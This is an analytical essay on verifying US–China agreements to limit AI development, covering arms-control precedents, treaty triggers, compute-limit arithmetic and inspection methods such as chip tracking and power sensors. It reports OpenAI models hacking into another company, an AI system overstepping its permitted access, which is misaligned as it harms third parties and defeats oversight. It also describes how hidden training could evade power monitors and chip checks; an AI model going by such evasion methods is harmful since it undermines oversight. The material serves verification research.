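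Attempts to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention ran into the problem Vaynman and Volpe describe. A laboratory can grow the same microbe to make a vaccine or a weapon, and biotechnology is used throughout medicine and industry. In 1992 Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to visit one another's sites, but the visits stopped before inspectors had entered Russia's military laboratories. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection system, arguing that it would fail to catch cheats but would expose defence research and commercial secrets.

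### The Iran nuclear deal

Nuclear technology also has both military and civilian uses, since the same centrifuges can enrich uranium for a bomb or for a power station. Unlike biotechnology, it has few uses outside energy and weapons, so inspectors learn little about the rest of a country's armed forces. Vaynman and Volpe think this helps explain why so many states accept nuclear inspections.

Iran's 2015 deal with six powers relied on breakout time, meaning here the time needed to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Iran reduced its stockpile of enriched uranium and its number of working centrifuges, which lengthened its breakout time from two or three months to about a year.

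The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitored the enrichment plants continuously, with cameras, electronic seals and instruments that measured enrichment. But the deal provided for no routine monitoring of military bases, and a dispute over access to a suspicious site could take up to 24 days to resolve. Critics called this a loophole. Coe and Vaynman reply that inspections of military bases could have given the United States targets for a future attack, and that imperfect monitoring may be the most a state in Iran's position can safely accept.

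The deal also had an unusual penalty, known as snapback. If a participant complained to the UN Security Council of a serious violation, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Permanent members can normally veto sanctions, but here they could veto only the vote to keep them lifted, so Russia and China could not use their vetoes to protect Iran.

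Inspection worked under the 2015 Iran nuclear deal, but the deal still collapsed. The United States withdrew in 2018 and restored its own sanctions while the IAEA was still reporting that Iran was within the limits. The deal's provision for restoring UN sanctions, known as snapback, was designed to punish Iran for cheating and gave Iran no comparable remedy when the United States left. Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019 and cut back the monitoring in 2021. By early 2023, an American official estimated that Iran could produce enough fissile material for one bomb in about 12 days.

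In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites, including enrichment plants that inspectors had visited for years. Iranian officials accused the IAEA of helping the attackers, although the locations of the main plants were already public. Iran then suspended cooperation with the agency. Britain, France and Germany triggered the snapback of UN sanctions in August, and the sanctions returned in September despite Russian and Chinese objections. At the end of 2025, inspectors could not verify what had happened to about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium.

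Iran complied for three years and still lost most of the economic benefits it had been promised, which gives the United States and China reason to doubt that complying with an AI regime would be rewarded. Snapback sanctions would also be hard to copy, because they relied on stronger states uniting against a weaker one, and no group of states could impose sanctions on Washington or Beijing as easily.

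### Where AI fits

Vaynman and Volpe place AI in the dead zone because an inspector might need to examine a system's inner workings to tell whether its purpose was military, and similar systems will run inside many other weapons and products. They suggest that states regulate observable behaviour rather than the technology itself, as the 1972 Incidents at Sea agreement did for warships. They acknowledge that a state could then respond only after the damage was done, which may be too late with superintelligence.

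Katzke and Futerman accept this for AI in general but make an exception for superintelligence projects, which would stand out because they need the very largest data centres. Such a project would also be separate from the rest of the economy, because the system has not been built and nobody depends on it yet. States could protect their secrets by keeping training chips away from the computers that run their military AI. Katzke and Futerman concede that all this could change if developers learn to spread training across many sites.

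Vaynman and Volpe's own criteria for distinguishability give this exception only partial support. The size criterion favours it, but a company with hundreds of millions of customers also needs huge data centres. Commercial and research development overlap almost completely, because improving a commercial coding model also improves a tool for AI research. A company can also run both kinds of work in the same building. Conversion can be very fast too. A shipyard needed years to build a battleship, but a company can switch suitable chips from serving customers to research by running different software.

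The claim that the project would be separate from the economy has a similar flaw. The chips, code and models that might produce superintelligence are already among the most valuable assets of private companies, and an inspector looking for a forbidden project would see them too. As Fujimoto and Benz point out, AI also has no equivalent of the neutron detector, which provides a physical measurement that experts on both sides would accept as proof.

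Katzke and Futerman's argument holds best for a single enormous training run in a purpose-built data centre, which resembles a battleship under construction. Intelligence recursion inside a commercial laboratory would look more like Biopreparat, with forbidden work done in buildings that also have a lawful use.

States may be able to make the difference easier to see, as the Soviet Union did when it put its missiles in silos. The United States and China could agree to confine large training runs to declared sites that do nothing else. This would give inspectors a clearer rule to check, because a large run anywhere else would be a violation, whatever its purpose. Companies would lose the freedom to move chips between training models and serving customers, which they value highly. The rule would also miss any recursive self-improvement that did not involve a large training run.

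## What should the rules of the road say?

A state can restrict how its rival behaves without restricting what its rival owns. The United States and the Soviet Union did this in a 1972 agreement on conduct at sea, which Vaynman and Volpe suggest as a model for AI.

### The Incidents at Sea agreement

In the late 1960s, American and Soviet warships bumped into one another, their aircraft passed dangerously close, and crews on both sides made threatening manoeuvres. Washington proposed talks in March 1968, Moscow accepted in November 1970, and the two countries signed the Incidents at Sea agreement in May 1972. According to Smith's *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, naval staffs needed only two nine-day sessions to negotiate it, because they kept the talks practical and away from political attention.

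The Federation of American Scientists' website lists the main rules. Ships had to avoid collisions, stay out of the other side's formations and use accepted international signals when they manoeuvred close together. Neither side could simulate attacks on the other's ships or aircraft. Spy ships could keep spying but had to stay at a safe distance. Each navy would normally give three to five days' notice of anything that might endanger ships or aircraft. The navies would report incidents through naval attachés in the two capitals and meet once a year to review how the rules were working. The first review led to a 1973 protocol that also protected nonmilitary ships from simulated attacks.

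The agreement was meant to stop an accident or a misunderstanding from starting a fight. It did not limit the number, size or weapons of either side's ships. In 1985 John Lehman, the US Navy Secretary, said that incidents were far less frequent than they had been in the 1960s and early 1970s. He was judging his own navy's work, but better relations do not easily explain the improvement, because he was speaking after several of the tensest years of the Cold War.

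Much of this could carry over to AI. Each state could announce its largest training runs before they begin and name an office to take calls about AI incidents at any hour. Regular reviews would matter more for AI than they did for ships, because AI changes faster. The 1973 protocol is a precedent for extending the rules to private companies. The MIRI draft treaty, by Scher and colleagues, has a counterpart to the rule on spy ships. It would let each state watch the other with satellites and other remote sensors, and would forbid interference with those sensors. The United States and China have some experience with this approach, since they signed an agreement on military maritime safety consultations in January 1998, according to FAS.

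The comparison with ships is limited because the captains could see each other's ships and neither wanted a collision, whereas an AI project may be invisible to a rival and its owner may want exactly the result the rival fears. Rules of conduct can help keep an AI accident from turning into a war, but a state could obey all of them while quietly building superintelligence. Preventing that would require rules about AI development itself.

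### What should trigger a rule?

A rule needs a trigger, a fact that both sides can establish and that makes the rule apply. Negotiators have sometimes left important activities out of treaties because they could not observe them. The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, for example, did not cover underground nuclear tests, which were hard to detect.

AI rules could be based on how much compute a project uses, what its models can do, what kind of work is under way, or how a state and its AI systems behave towards the other side.

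| Trigger | Example of a rule | What outsiders or inspectors could observe | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Compute** | No training run above 10²⁴ FLOP | Chips, buildings, electricity use | Developers learn to do more with less compute |
| **Capability** | Consult the rival before using a model that passes an agreed test | Test results | The model already exists, and tests become too easy |
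| **Activity** | No AI research without human direction | Work records, interviews with staff | The change is gradual, and the evidence is inside companies |
| **Conduct** | No AI agents in the rival's computer systems, and no hidden projects | Intrusions, construction work | Culprits are hard to identify, and dangerous work can continue without any breach |

Capability is closest to what states fear. Scher and colleagues would prefer to base their limits on it, but nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before a developer trains it. A capability rule can still control what happens after training, such as whether the developer may release the model or use it for AI research.

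Capability tests also become too easy as models improve. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures models by the length of the tasks they can complete. As Understanding AI explains, METR hired programmers and timed them on the same tasks. GPT-2 could only do tasks that took people about two seconds, while GPT-5 could do tasks that took about three hours. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that METR could say only that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview managed "at least" 16 hours, which was near the limit of what METR's tasks could measure. If a rule had required consultations once a model could handle 40-hour tasks, the two governments could not have told from METR's tests whether that model had reached the threshold.

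OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed perplexity as a measure, and OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) recommends using it to compare developers' models. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in text it has not seen before, and lower scores are better. On the logarithmic scale OpenAI uses, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and OpenAI's newest models below 0.8. A perplexity limit may stay useful longer than a compute limit, because a developer that found a more efficient way to train would get a better score.

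A perplexity limit would have its own weaknesses. The commentator thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the score covers only pretraining, the early stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4, which was almost three years older, because nearly all of OpenAI's progress between them came from post-training, the further training that follows. Scores also vary with the training data and with how each developer divides text into tokens. American and Chinese laboratories would need a shared test text that none of them had trained on. Even then, nobody has been able to predict which abilities will appear at which score, so negotiators would have to guess the score at which models become dangerous.

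Conduct rules became more urgent in 2026. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI paused some of its training after finding that its models had hacked into another company, Hugging Face. If they had broken into a Chinese ministry instead, Beijing would have had to decide whether the breach was an accident or an attack. Washington and Beijing could agree to keep their companies' agents out of each other's systems and to report any breach at once through a fixed channel. A prompt admission would be valuable because the victim may not be able to tell whose agents were responsible.

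A conduct rule could also cover hardening, or protecting a project against sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that if a state hardens its project while refusing transparency and negotiation, its rivals can reasonably conclude that its intentions are hostile. But developers need security to stop criminals from stealing their models. A sensible rule would therefore permit encryption and staff vetting but treat moving a large group of chips inside a mountain as a breach. The MIRI draft already forbids states from concealing chips or splitting them up to escape registration.

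### The MIRI draft agreement

The draft by Scher and colleagues is the fullest attempt to write such rules. It defines superintelligence as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could safely test for that, so if a state breaks the training limits without permission, the draft allows the other parties to presume that it is trying to build superintelligence, without having to prove its intent.

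The limits apply to the total compute that a developer uses in training.

| Training compute | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No report or approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, including code and data; written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site; approved techniques only |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on a model that predates the agreement | Prohibited |

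The last rule deals with models that governments cannot recall. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and published many of them for anyone to download. States could not stop people from using the published models, but could stop developers from making large improvements to them.

Chip registration supports the training limits. Any connected group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia AI chip, would have to be in a declared facility. The threshold is set so that an unregistered group could do small training runs but would struggle to do a forbidden one. Running efficiently, 16 H100s would reach 10²² FLOP in about a week but would need two years to reach 10²⁴. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. Each state would have 120 days to find groups above the threshold, move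 them into declared facilities and register them. It would then update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips.

The draft also restricts research, because better methods could defeat limits on compute. The restrictions cover ways to make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, ways to spread training across unmonitored sites, and better AI chips and chip manufacturing. An international technical body would decide which work could continue under monitoring and which had to stop. States could not fund, teach or publish the prohibited work. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they see no other way to keep the compute limits effective.

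Research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery and climate modelling, would remain legal. The technical body could also exempt safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology from the training limits, even above 10²⁴ FLOP, although the United States or China could veto any exemption. The boundary between legal and banned research would be hard to apply, because a method that helps a model reason about drug molecules may also help it reason about other subjects.

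People could also keep using existing AI models under monitoring. Scher and colleagues allowed this because the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to do much towards building superintelligence. They warn that once a model can automate a substantial part of AI development, controls must cover how people run it as well as how they train it. By late 2026, models were much closer to that point. The research restrictions would still prohibit the dangerous work, but inspectors would have to distinguish it from ordinary programming on the same chips.

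### How quickly a compute limit ages

If a capability takes C FLOP to train today, and training becomes g times more efficient each year, then after t years it will take C/gᵗ. Scher and colleagues use a historical average of g = 3. At that rate, a capability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today will need about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years. A limit of 5 × 10²⁵ would block it for less than eight months.

The same arithmetic applies to MIRI's numbers. If efficiency kept improving threefold a year, a developer could match DeepSeek-R1 without exceeding 10²⁴ FLOP after about 15 months. After two years, 16 unregistered H100s could complete a training run in less than three months that would take them two years today. The draft's research restrictions are meant to prevent this.

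Estimates of g differ widely, and progress is not steady. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that one invention, the transformer (the design behind today's language models), cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. OpenAI's *AI and efficiency* found that the rate of progress between 2012 and 2019 varied widely by task. The table converts some of its results into yearly gains and applies them to a capability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today.

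| Basis for the estimate | Yearly efficiency gain | FLOP needed after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Image recognition, doubling every 17 months | 1.6 times | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
| Average used by Scher and colleagues | 3 times | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| Translation, 61 times in three years | 3.9 times | 6.5 × 10²⁴ |
| Playing Go, 8 times in one year | 8 times | 1.6 × 10²⁴ |

The OpenAI figures come from older, narrower systems, so they are poor forecasts for today's models. But the highest and lowest results differ by a factor of 24, which shows how much the results depend on the choice of g.

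Efficiency gains may also be speeding up. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi describes METR's investigation of Anthropic, which found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times. If efficiency gains also came twice as fast, a threefold yearly gain would become ninefold, and a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would take 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP in two years. This is only an illustration, because capability and efficiency need not accelerate together.

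A compute limit therefore needs a procedure for revising it. Under the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body could lower a limit immediately if delay would be dangerous. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it, so either of them could bring back an outdated limit by doing nothing.

Negotiators could reverse that default, so that the limit would fall by two-thirds every year unless both states agreed to hold it steady. The snapback in the Iran deal worked similarly, because a veto could not keep sanctions from returning. The inspectors who monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would see how capable models of that size were becoming, and their findings would help the two states decide whether the limit was falling too fast or too slowly.

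As the limit falls, inspectors would have to look for smaller and smaller groups of chips. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence agencies can probably find a data centre with 10,000 advanced chips. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect that groups of fewer than 100 could be very hard to find. Eventually the limit would reach consumer computers, which they doubt anyone could or should monitor. Lowering the limit can therefore keep a compute rule useful for some years, but not indefinitely.

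### Can anyone tell when an intelligence recursion has begun?

A ban on intelligence recursion would not become outdated in this way, because it would apply however little compute the work required. Hendrycks and Khoja think disruption would clearly be justified if a huge fleet of AI systems were designing the next generation without human help.

But such a fleet might look like any other busy data centre from the outside. Anthropic acknowledges in *When AI builds itself* that public tests cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that the evidence has to come from inside the companies.

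In September 2026, Anthropic published some of that evidence in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which includes figures for how much of the company's AI research its model, Claude, carries out. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic used a scale developed by Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At AL5, it would find a problem, decide what to do, and develop, test and deploy a solution by itself.

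In August 2026, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above. Anthropic found none at AL5, the level a recursion would require.

METR concluded that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration it found at Anthropic. According to thezvi, METR's Ajeya Cotra thought the company had crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy. If the two governments had set their redline at AL5, Anthropic would not have crossed it, even though AI research was speeding up in the way the redline was supposed to prevent.

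A rival government would also have reason to distrust the numbers. Anthropic compiled its index from internal records, including Slack messages. It plans to bring in independent evaluators with access similar to that of its own risk teams, but Beijing might not trust evaluators invited by an American company. METR had unusually deep access to Anthropic, yet the company removed some key findings from the published report.

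The share of work that AI does is also a poor guide to how fast research is moving. A reader of the Redwood Research blog objected in a comment that such figures don't account for how AI changes the work a company chooses to do. If agents run thousands of minor experiments that nobody would otherwise have run, AI's share of the work will rise much faster than the company's progress.

Human bottlenecks can have a similar effect. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude produces so much code that human review has become the constraint. Suppose writing code takes up 60% of a project's time, and AI makes that part ten times faster. The project then takes 46% of its original time, so it is only about 2.2 times as fast, even though AI writes nearly all the code.

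Researchers disagree about how much help from AI it would take to double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic estimated that it would take a productivity gain about ten times larger than the one it had observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* takes this to mean speeding up researchers' work about 40-fold, and guesses that about fivefold would be enough. Two inspectors with the same records could therefore reach very different conclusions about how close a laboratory was to a recursion.

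Recursion has no obvious starting point, so the two states could agree on several earlier thresholds. They might have to consult each other when AI led half of a laboratory's research, accept an inspection when it led three-quarters, and never let any of the research reach AL5. These percentages are only examples, and both sides would have to measure AI's share of research in the same way.

The rules could also specify what people must do. They could require named employees to choose the research goals, approve every large experiment and authorise each new model before it helps to build its successor. Inspectors could check the records and interview the people who signed them. But approval could become a formality, because someone who signs hundreds of plans a day is not really directing the research. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used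 internal platform in August, and made more than a billion decisions that month. Automated monitors checked every action, but in a typical week they referred only about 50 high-priority cases to a person.

### Precise and ambiguous redlines

Critics have said that MAIM's threats of sabotage cannot work without clear redlines. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that recursion is a usable redline and that deterrence does not need exact ones. American generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, yet no rival has taken down the American power grid. Laws also rely on vague words such as "reasonable" and still influence how people behave. Hendrycks and Khoja add that tax law, which mostly avoids such words, is especially fragile.

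They accept that a redline can be too vague, and give "AGI" as an example. They propose starting with a rough redline and clarifying it through regular talks. If talks failed, a mild early act of sabotage would show the rival that it had gone too far.

Scher and colleagues prefer numerical limits because they avoid arguments about what words mean. They cite the 1974 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. David Abecassis, who co-wrote the draft, has also objected that recursion might lead to superintelligence within days or weeks, leaving rivals no time to act once they noticed it. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections allow months or years, and that better inspection would let states set earlier redlines if they needed more time. But an earlier redline would probably have to be more precise, because nothing dramatic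 happens when, for example, AI's share of research passes 50%.

Hendrycks and Khoja's comparisons are also weaker than they look. A power grid failure is obvious to everyone, but a recursion may develop a few percentage points at a time. A court can settle disagreements about what is "reasonable", but no court can settle a dispute between Washington and Beijing about what counts as autonomous research.

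Suppose State A thinks the redline is at 80% AI-led research, while State B thinks it is at 50%. When State A reaches 60%, it believes it is complying, but State B is preparing to sabotage it. Publishing a redline of 50% would prevent this misunderstanding, but State A could then stay at 49% for years, ready to cross whenever it chose. If State A did not know where the redline was, it would have more reason to stay well below it.

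The two states could set exact thresholds for when State A must give notice, answer questions or admit inspectors, since mistakes at those steps would do little harm. Mistakes over the use of force would be more serious, so State B would not say exactly how far past those thresholds State A could go before State B used force.

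## How can a rival's computing power and training runs be inspected?

An exact threshold helps only if inspectors can tell when a state has crossed it. To check a limit on training compute, they need to find the state's AI chips, count them, confirm what they are running, and look for undeclared sites. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues point out that a state can cheat by lying about a declared job, running an extra job on known chips, or using hidden chips. A cheating state will choose the method inspectors are least likely to notice, so thorough inspection of declared data centres does little to prevent cheating if nobody is looking for hidden ones.

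### Finding and counting the chips

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips rather than relying on finding secret data centres. A covert data centre may be hard to spot, and a developer may be able to spread one training run over several sites. But the chips come from very few suppliers. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and ASML alone makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors at those factories could record each new chip and follow it to a declared data centre.

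For chips already sold, each state would declare what it has. Inspectors would then visit the sites, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. Scher and Thiergart think these visits could start immediately if governments allowed them.

The count would begin with millions of chips not yet traced to specific companies. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the rest, Epoch attributes about 1.1 million to China and 3.4 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further tracing would still leave roughly a million unaccounted for. Knowing who owns a chip also does not reveal where it is. Epoch's catalogue of large data centres, which draws on permits, company documents and satellite images, covers only 15% of the chips.

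Inspectors would not have to check every chip on a register. If a share f of the registered chips is missing, n random checks will find at least one gap with probability

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If 1% of the chips in a register are missing, inspectors who check 300 at random have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. If 0.1% are missing, which is 1,000 chips in a register of a million, the same 300 checks have only a 26% chance, and inspectors would need about 3,000 to get back to 95%. Sampling therefore exposes large diversions more reliably than small ones, and it cannot reveal chips that never entered the register.

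Chips could also report their own location. A chip would answer signed messages from servers around the world, and the delay would set a maximum distance between the chip and each server. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a ten-millisecond round trip puts the chip within 1,000 kilometres of the server. This would spare the inspected state some visits and reveal only the chip's rough position. But each chip would sign its replies with a secret key, and anyone who extracted the key could answer from somewhere else. Scher and Thiergart think chips probably need better protection against tampering before states can rely on this method.

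### Accounting for what the chips do

Once inspectors know how many chips a data centre has, they can check whether declared work accounts for all of its computing. How large a gap they can tolerate depends on the limit they are enforcing. A site with 10,000 chips has 240,000 chip-hours a day. If confirmed jobs account for 95% of them, the unexplained 5% equals 500 chips running around the clock. At the speed of an H100, 500 chips would need about 58 days to reach the MIRI draft's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP, and almost 16 years to reach 10²⁶.

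Inspectors also have to confirm that the declared jobs happened. They could repeat randomly chosen parts of a training run and check whether the results match. They would do this in a "trusted cluster", a small data centre that both sides secure. The inspectors would supply and guard the chips, and the inspected state would control what information left the building.

Baker and colleagues sort the possible checks into six layers. Each layer could in principle expose every kind of cheating by itself, so using several would give some protection if one failed.

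| Layer | What it shows | What it must not reveal | Who has to trust it | State of development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Security features in AI chips** | Which code and data a chip used | Models, code and user data | Inspectors must trust the rival's chips and their makers | Basic versions exist, but probably not secure against a state |
| **Network taps** | Data moving between chips or out of the site | The content of that data | Both sides must trust the devices, or be able to watch them | Designs, with the strongest needing new hardware |
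| **Physical sensors** | Power use and other signs of activity | Details of models and methods | Both sides must trust the sensors | Laboratory tests and simulations |
| **Whistleblower programmes** | Violations that staff know about | Secrets unrelated to the rules | Staff must trust that they will be safe | Could start soon |
| **Staff interviews** | Violations that staff let slip | Secrets unrelated to the rules | The inspected state must trust interviewers to stay on the agreed subject | Could start soon |
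| **National intelligence** | Hidden sites, purchases and plans | The agency's own sources | Other states must trust the agency's account | Already in use |

### Features built into chips

Some AI chips already have secure boot, which lets them start only with approved system software. That software could sign a certificate for every job, recording which code and data produced which model. A related feature, confidential computing, lets several parties run an agreed program on their combined data without revealing that data to one another. Inspectors could use it to check a model they were not allowed to copy.

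This layer gives the most direct view of a chip's work, but it relies on hardware that the suspected state operates and may have designed and manufactured. Baker and colleagues note that lone researchers with small budgets have defeated leading companies' security features. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's equivalent features in 2024. Engineers usually cannot repair a flaw in the hardware itself after manufacture, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

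A more drastic version would make chips stop working unless they regularly received a new licence, so chips at a hidden site would soon become useless. But whoever issued the licences could also switch off a rival's AI industry. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any such step, but neither Washington nor Beijing is likely to accept even a shared off switch until they trust each other a good deal.

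### Network taps

Separate devices avoid some of these problems because engineers can design them for security alone and fit them to existing chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a gateway on every cable that connects a data centre to the outside world. The gateway would compute a hash of all the data passing through, which is a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes but does not reveal the data.

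The inspectors would keep only the hashes. Later they would choose some at random, and the operator would have to produce the matching data inside a secure facility, where computers would repeat the work and check whether it followed the rules. By the same sampling formula, 3,200 random checks would give inspectors a 96% chance of catching an operator who misreported one record in a thousand.

The gateway would not need a processor that both sides trust. Optical splitters would copy the light in the cable, so the inspected state could see everything the device sent to the inspectors and confirm that it was only hashes. Inspectors would still have to watch the building to make sure that no data left through another cable or a transmitter. Because the gateway is designed to catch the results of hidden work as they leave the building, it might miss an AI system that spent months improving its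 successor inside and sent out very little. Taps on the links between chips would reveal more, but Baker and colleagues say that the strongest versions would require manufacturers to redesign the hardware around the chips.

Inspectors could also limit a data centre's connections instead of recording them. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast links inside each group and very slow links to everything else. A group could still answer users' questions, because text needs little bandwidth, but it could not efficiently join other groups in a large training run. A group of 128 chips as fast as the H100 would need 62 years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP but only about 226 days to reach 10²⁴, so this method suits a high ceiling on training compute better than a low one.

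### Power sensors

Every operation uses energy, and an inspector can put a meter on a power cable without touching the operator's software. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, worked out how much hidden computing a power meter can rule out. In their model, the energy a machine uses is

E = r₁C₁ + r₂C₂ + E₀,

where C₁ and C₂ are the numbers of declared and hidden operations, r₁ and r₂ are the average energy each kind uses, and E₀ covers everything else, such as cooling. The meter shows only E. Suppose the declared work could plausibly have used anything from 80 to 100 units of energy. If it actually used 80, hidden work could use another 20 and the total would still look honest.

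Measurements on Nvidia's A100 chips showed that this uncertainty is large. In the worst case, inspectors using the meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of what the machine could do at full speed in its declared number format. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a faster format. When inspectors could repeat the declared work, under the strictest conditions Kimpson and colleagues considered, the margin fell to 5.9%. If the same margin applied to 100,000 H100s, hidden work could reach 10²⁶ operations in about 196 days, or 10²⁴ in about two. Inspectors can use total power to catch a large false claim about how busy a data centre is, but not to enforce a low limit on computation.

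The pattern of power use is more informative than the total. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (September 2026), Gargiulo and Kulp used a probe clamped around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 to record 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of computing. They then trained software to distinguish between training, inference and non-AI work. It was right 97% of the time on models it had not been trained on. Training was recognizable mainly by the moment in each step when the chip updates the model's internal numbers.

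Gargiulo and Kulp then disguised training as inference in four ways. They tested the software on each disguise after giving it examples of only the other three. It caught at least 99% of the training under three disguises but only 48% to 88% under the hardest, depending on the model. An extra rule raised that to at least 98%. The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%, so an evader would have needed more chips or more time.

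Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tried to detect hidden training without having to predict how it would be disguised. He recorded the supply current of an H200 GPU doing only permitted work and built a monitor to flag anything that looked different. In its main test, the monitor caught all 188 episodes of hidden training, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. But if training made up about 5% of the recordings used to set the alarm threshold, the monitor missed the best-hidden training and gave no sign that anything was wrong. Inspectors would therefore have to witness the recordings and regularly test the monitor with training they had arranged themselves.

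Kimpson tested one chip and one small model, whereas a company serves many models to millions of users. Inspectors would need recordings of every kind of permitted work. An alarm would show only that the chip had done something undeclared, which might be an innocent software change. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in a nuclear inspection, which inspectors ask about before making any accusation.

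Inspectors are more likely to be allowed a power meter at the entrance to a data centre than a probe on every chip. In large training runs, thousands of chips calculate together and then exchange results about once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls in a rhythm. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), Kimpson, Baker and Graham simulated a meter that detects this rhythm. It identified at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The best disguise hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a full day the meter detected at least 87% of the disguised runs. In small experiments, training an equally good model with that disguise took 93% to 267% more compute. These results are encouraging, but nobody has reproduced them at a real data centre, and other equipment with a similar rhythm could set off the alarm.

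Even if these sensors separated training from inference perfectly, they could not distinguish AI agents that write code and design experiments from agents serving customers, because both run as inference. A limit on training runs is therefore easier to check with sensors than a ban on intelligence recursion. To check the ban, inspectors would also need records of the agents' work or people willing to describe it.

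### People

A large AI project needs many people, any of whom might reveal a violation. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, excluding most of the builders, technicians and suppliers. Staff could see some of what their employer had declared and, in regular private meetings, tell inspectors if any of it was false. Interviews could also expose a violation that nobody meant to reveal, because a large group would find it hard to keep a false story consistent. Both the meetings and the interviews would need a narrow list of permitted subjects, so that an engineer could confirm that a training run had taken place without explaining how it worked.

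Whistleblowing and interviews can also protect the technical checks, since tampering with chips or sensors would require accomplices. It is unclear how well they would work, because a state could staff a secret project with a small, closely watched group, and reporting it to a rival power might count as treason unless domestic law made an exception. Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons network, ran for well over a decade before Vladimir Pasechnik, one of its scientists, defected. As AI takes over more of the research, inspectors will also have fewer people to interview.

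National intelligence agencies can intercept messages, recruit sources, watch purchases and study satellite images without the other side's cooperation. The International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of violations from these agencies rather than from its own inspectors. But it is hard to persuade anyone else without exposing sources. Intelligence works best as a reason to ask for an inspection, which can then produce evidence that both sides have seen.

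### How large would a hidden training run be?

An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at its peak. A training run might achieve 40% of that, or 4 × 10¹⁴. Ten thousand chips would do 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second and reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 2.5 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 290 days. Including cooling and other equipment, each chip might need 1.5 kilowatts, so all ten thousand would need 15 megawatts.

| H100 chips | Power | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP |
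|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 150 MW | 29 days | 7 hours |
| 10,000 | 15 MW | 290 days | 2.9 days |
| 1,000 | 1.5 MW | 7.9 years | 29 days |
| 100 | 0.15 MW | 79 years | 290 days |

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that states could find most data centres with 10,000 H100s if nobody were trying to hide them. They estimate that such a site uses 10 megawatts, or about one kilowatt a chip. A data centre of that size needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on such a small building. Software that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below. This is a single analysis, and intelligence agencies may do better, but the number of candidates grows quickly as the sites get smaller. A 2023 estimate put the worldwide number of data centres at between 335 and 1,325 above 10 megawatts, and between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts.

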